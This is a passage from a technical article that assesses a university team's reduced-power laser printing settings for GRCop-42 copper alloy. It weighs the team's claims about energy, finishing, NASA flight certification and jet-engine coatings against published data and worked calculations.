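At equal track spacing, the 500-watt setting used more laser energy per volume than the 700-watt one, although Fadhel and colleagues expect lower laser power to reduce energy use per part. For the 100-cubic-centimeter part, the laser would deliver 11.1 kilowatt-hours at 500 watts and 6.6 at 700. The rest of the machine also uses electricity throughout the print. The EOS M 290 draws 2.4 kilowatts on average, six times the maximum output of its laser. If a DED printer drew 3 kilowatts at either setting, printing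 the part would use about 67 kilowatt-hours at 500 watts and 28 at 700.

Electricity is a small cost. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $6. Lower laser power could save more by reducing strain on the optics, as Fadhel and colleagues suggest, because weaker light causes weaker reflections. But the laser, nozzle and motors would run more than twice as long. The team didn't measure wear, so it is unclear which effect would matter more.

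### Finishing the part

Fadhel and colleagues also say that lower power can improve the surface and reduce distortion and defects, which would mean less machining and heat treatment. They don't report surface roughness or distortion at any power. They machined the outer shell off their successful cylinders, so these prints don't show that the new settings reduce finishing work.

NASA engineer Paul Gradl said the agency had scrapped several parts because someone missed something during finishing, according to 3D Printing Industry's *NASA turns rocket alloys into flight-ready hardware through iterative post processing* (2026). Sintavia skips one finishing step, hot isostatic pressing, because its printed metal is already dense enough, and says this reduces time and cost.

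The largest documented savings come from printing chambers instead of making them conventionally. *Maturation of Additive Manufactured Aerospace Alloys* (Park, Gradl and colleagues, 2022) reports that printing rocket engine parts can cut costs by more than half and make delivery two to ten times as fast. Companies can already get those savings with L-PBF.

### What a flight part has to pass

A combustion chamber has to work reliably as well as look solid. NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021) contains 115 requirements for printed parts on crewed spacecraft, with guidance on adapting them for uncrewed missions. It covers both powder DED and L-PBF. NASA sorts parts into classes A, B and C based on the consequences of failure, how heavily the parts are loaded and how hard they are to print and inspect. A crewed rocket's chamber would most likely be in class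 A, which has the strictest rules.

For a metal part in class A, the manufacturer has to do the following, among other things:

1. **Fix the process.** The manufacturer records the powder specification, printer settings, software and heat treatment. Approval applies to one machine, identified by its serial number. A second machine of the same make and configuration can qualify with fewer tests.
2. **Inspect the metal.** Technicians examine at least 6 square centimeters of cross-section at 50 times magnification or more. The metal must be free of harmful defects even when the settings drift to the limits of what the manufacturer allows. For L-PBF, NASA's examples of harmful defects include single pores wider than 0.1 millimeters and total porosity above 0.25 percent.
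3. **Press it.** NASA requires hot isostatic pressing but can grant exceptions if the part is too large or the treatment brings little benefit.
4. **Break samples.** The minimum is 39 mechanical tests: 15 for tensile strength, six more for strength at other temperatures, 15 for fatigue and three for resistance to cracking. Allowing the printer to restart after an interruption can add ten more.
5. **Measure the variation.** Full approval of the strength and fatigue values that designers use takes samples from at least five lots of powder and ten lots of printed or heat-treated metal.
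6. **Test the part itself.** The manufacturer prints and examines a trial part, then inspects each production part and tests samples that were printed alongside it.

Washington State has reported none of these measurements for its six settings. The rule about drifting settings would be especially hard to meet, because the team found individual configurations that worked but didn't determine how far each setting could drift before the print failed.

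A shared university printer would also need changes. In its equipment rules, NASA (2026) requires each powder-fed machine to print only one material, because leftover powder could contaminate the next part. Manufacturers can ask to adapt this rule, and a printer with two feeders for joining Inconel and GRCop-42 would need such an exception.

Fadhel and colleagues argue that lower laser power makes certification faster because the metal varies less between builds, but they report no repeat prints, so they have no evidence of lower variation. A DED process would also start well behind L-PBF in certification. Park and colleagues list GRCop-42 among the few printed alloys that NASA has qualified for rocket engines, and report more than 41,000 seconds of test firing for chambers made of GRCop alloys. NASA allows manufacturers to reuse outside data only if the printing process was fundamentally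 the same, so strength data from L-PBF wouldn't count for DED.

Even at a large aerospace company like Northrop, qualifying each new printing process still involves a slow and costly cycle of test samples, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Northrop's single-piece tanks created a new certification challenge* (2026).

However, NASA also supports part of the case for AI-guided search. It warns that developing a process for a new material on a new type of machine can take many times as much effort as the final qualification. A program that shortens this development could therefore save far more than the cost of a few prints. But NASA also expects the manufacturer to show which variables matter and how tightly to control them, in addition to finding a setting that works.

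### Coatings for jet engines

Fadhel and colleagues write that if GRCop-42 coatings let jet engines run 50 °C hotter, fuel efficiency could improve by up to 10 percent, but they cite no source for the figure.

The coating is unlikely to allow such an increase. Park and colleagues give maximum working temperatures of about 750 °C for copper alloys and 900 °C for nickel alloys, so the coating would reach its limit before the metal it was meant to protect. It would also be a poor heat shield because it conducts so well. If 1 megawatt per square meter flowed through a coating half a millimeter thick, with a conductivity of 300 W/m·K, the temperature would drop by

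1,000,000 × 0.0005 / 300 = 1.7 °C

and the nickel alloy underneath would be almost as hot as the surface. Engine makers usually protect hot parts with ceramic coatings, which conduct heat poorly. A copper layer could still be useful for spreading heat sideways from a hot spot, as long as the part stays cool enough for copper.

The claimed 10 percent fuel saving from a 50 °C increase also looks much too high. In the simplest textbook model of a jet engine, efficiency depends on how much the engine compresses the air and not on the peak temperature. Real compressors and turbines waste some energy, which makes a higher temperature somewhat helpful. One example is an engine that compresses air from 15 °C to 40 times its original pressure, with a compressor and turbine that are each 90 percent efficient. Raising the temperature of the gas entering the turbine from 1,500 to 1,550 °C increases this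 engine's efficiency from about 49.8 to 50.2 percent, which saves around 1 percent of the fuel. Designers could save more by also raising the pressure or using less cooling air, but a 10 percent saving would need strong evidence.

### Universities and small companies

The argument for wider access is much stronger for research than for flight parts. Washington State's materials scientists already had a 1,000-watt printer, but after 37 failures they still had no GRCop-42 sample to study. If the new settings are repeatable, the scientists can now print samples, test heat treatments and study the joint with Inconel without buying a stronger laser or needing NASA certification.

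Other universities own similar equipment. The University of Houston's *Metal Additive Manufacturing Facility* has an Optomec DED machine that can print reflective metals and deposit four materials at once. Such a lab could use it for experiments that are difficult in a powder bed, such as adding copper alloy to an existing part or gradually changing from one metal to another.

Fadhel and colleagues also published their settings, whereas Sintavia keeps its settings secret. Park and colleagues note that companies have tested many printed alloys but keep most of the data to themselves. The published settings are incomplete, but they are still useful to a small lab that can't afford dozens of failed prints. They would be more useful if the team added the powder flow in grams per minute and the settings of its own failed prints.

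A small rocket company that needs a chamber would probably spend less by ordering one from an L-PBF supplier with tested settings than by developing and qualifying its own DED process. The Washington State settings would make more sense for a company that already owns a DED machine and wants to add copper alloy to a part too large for a powder bed.
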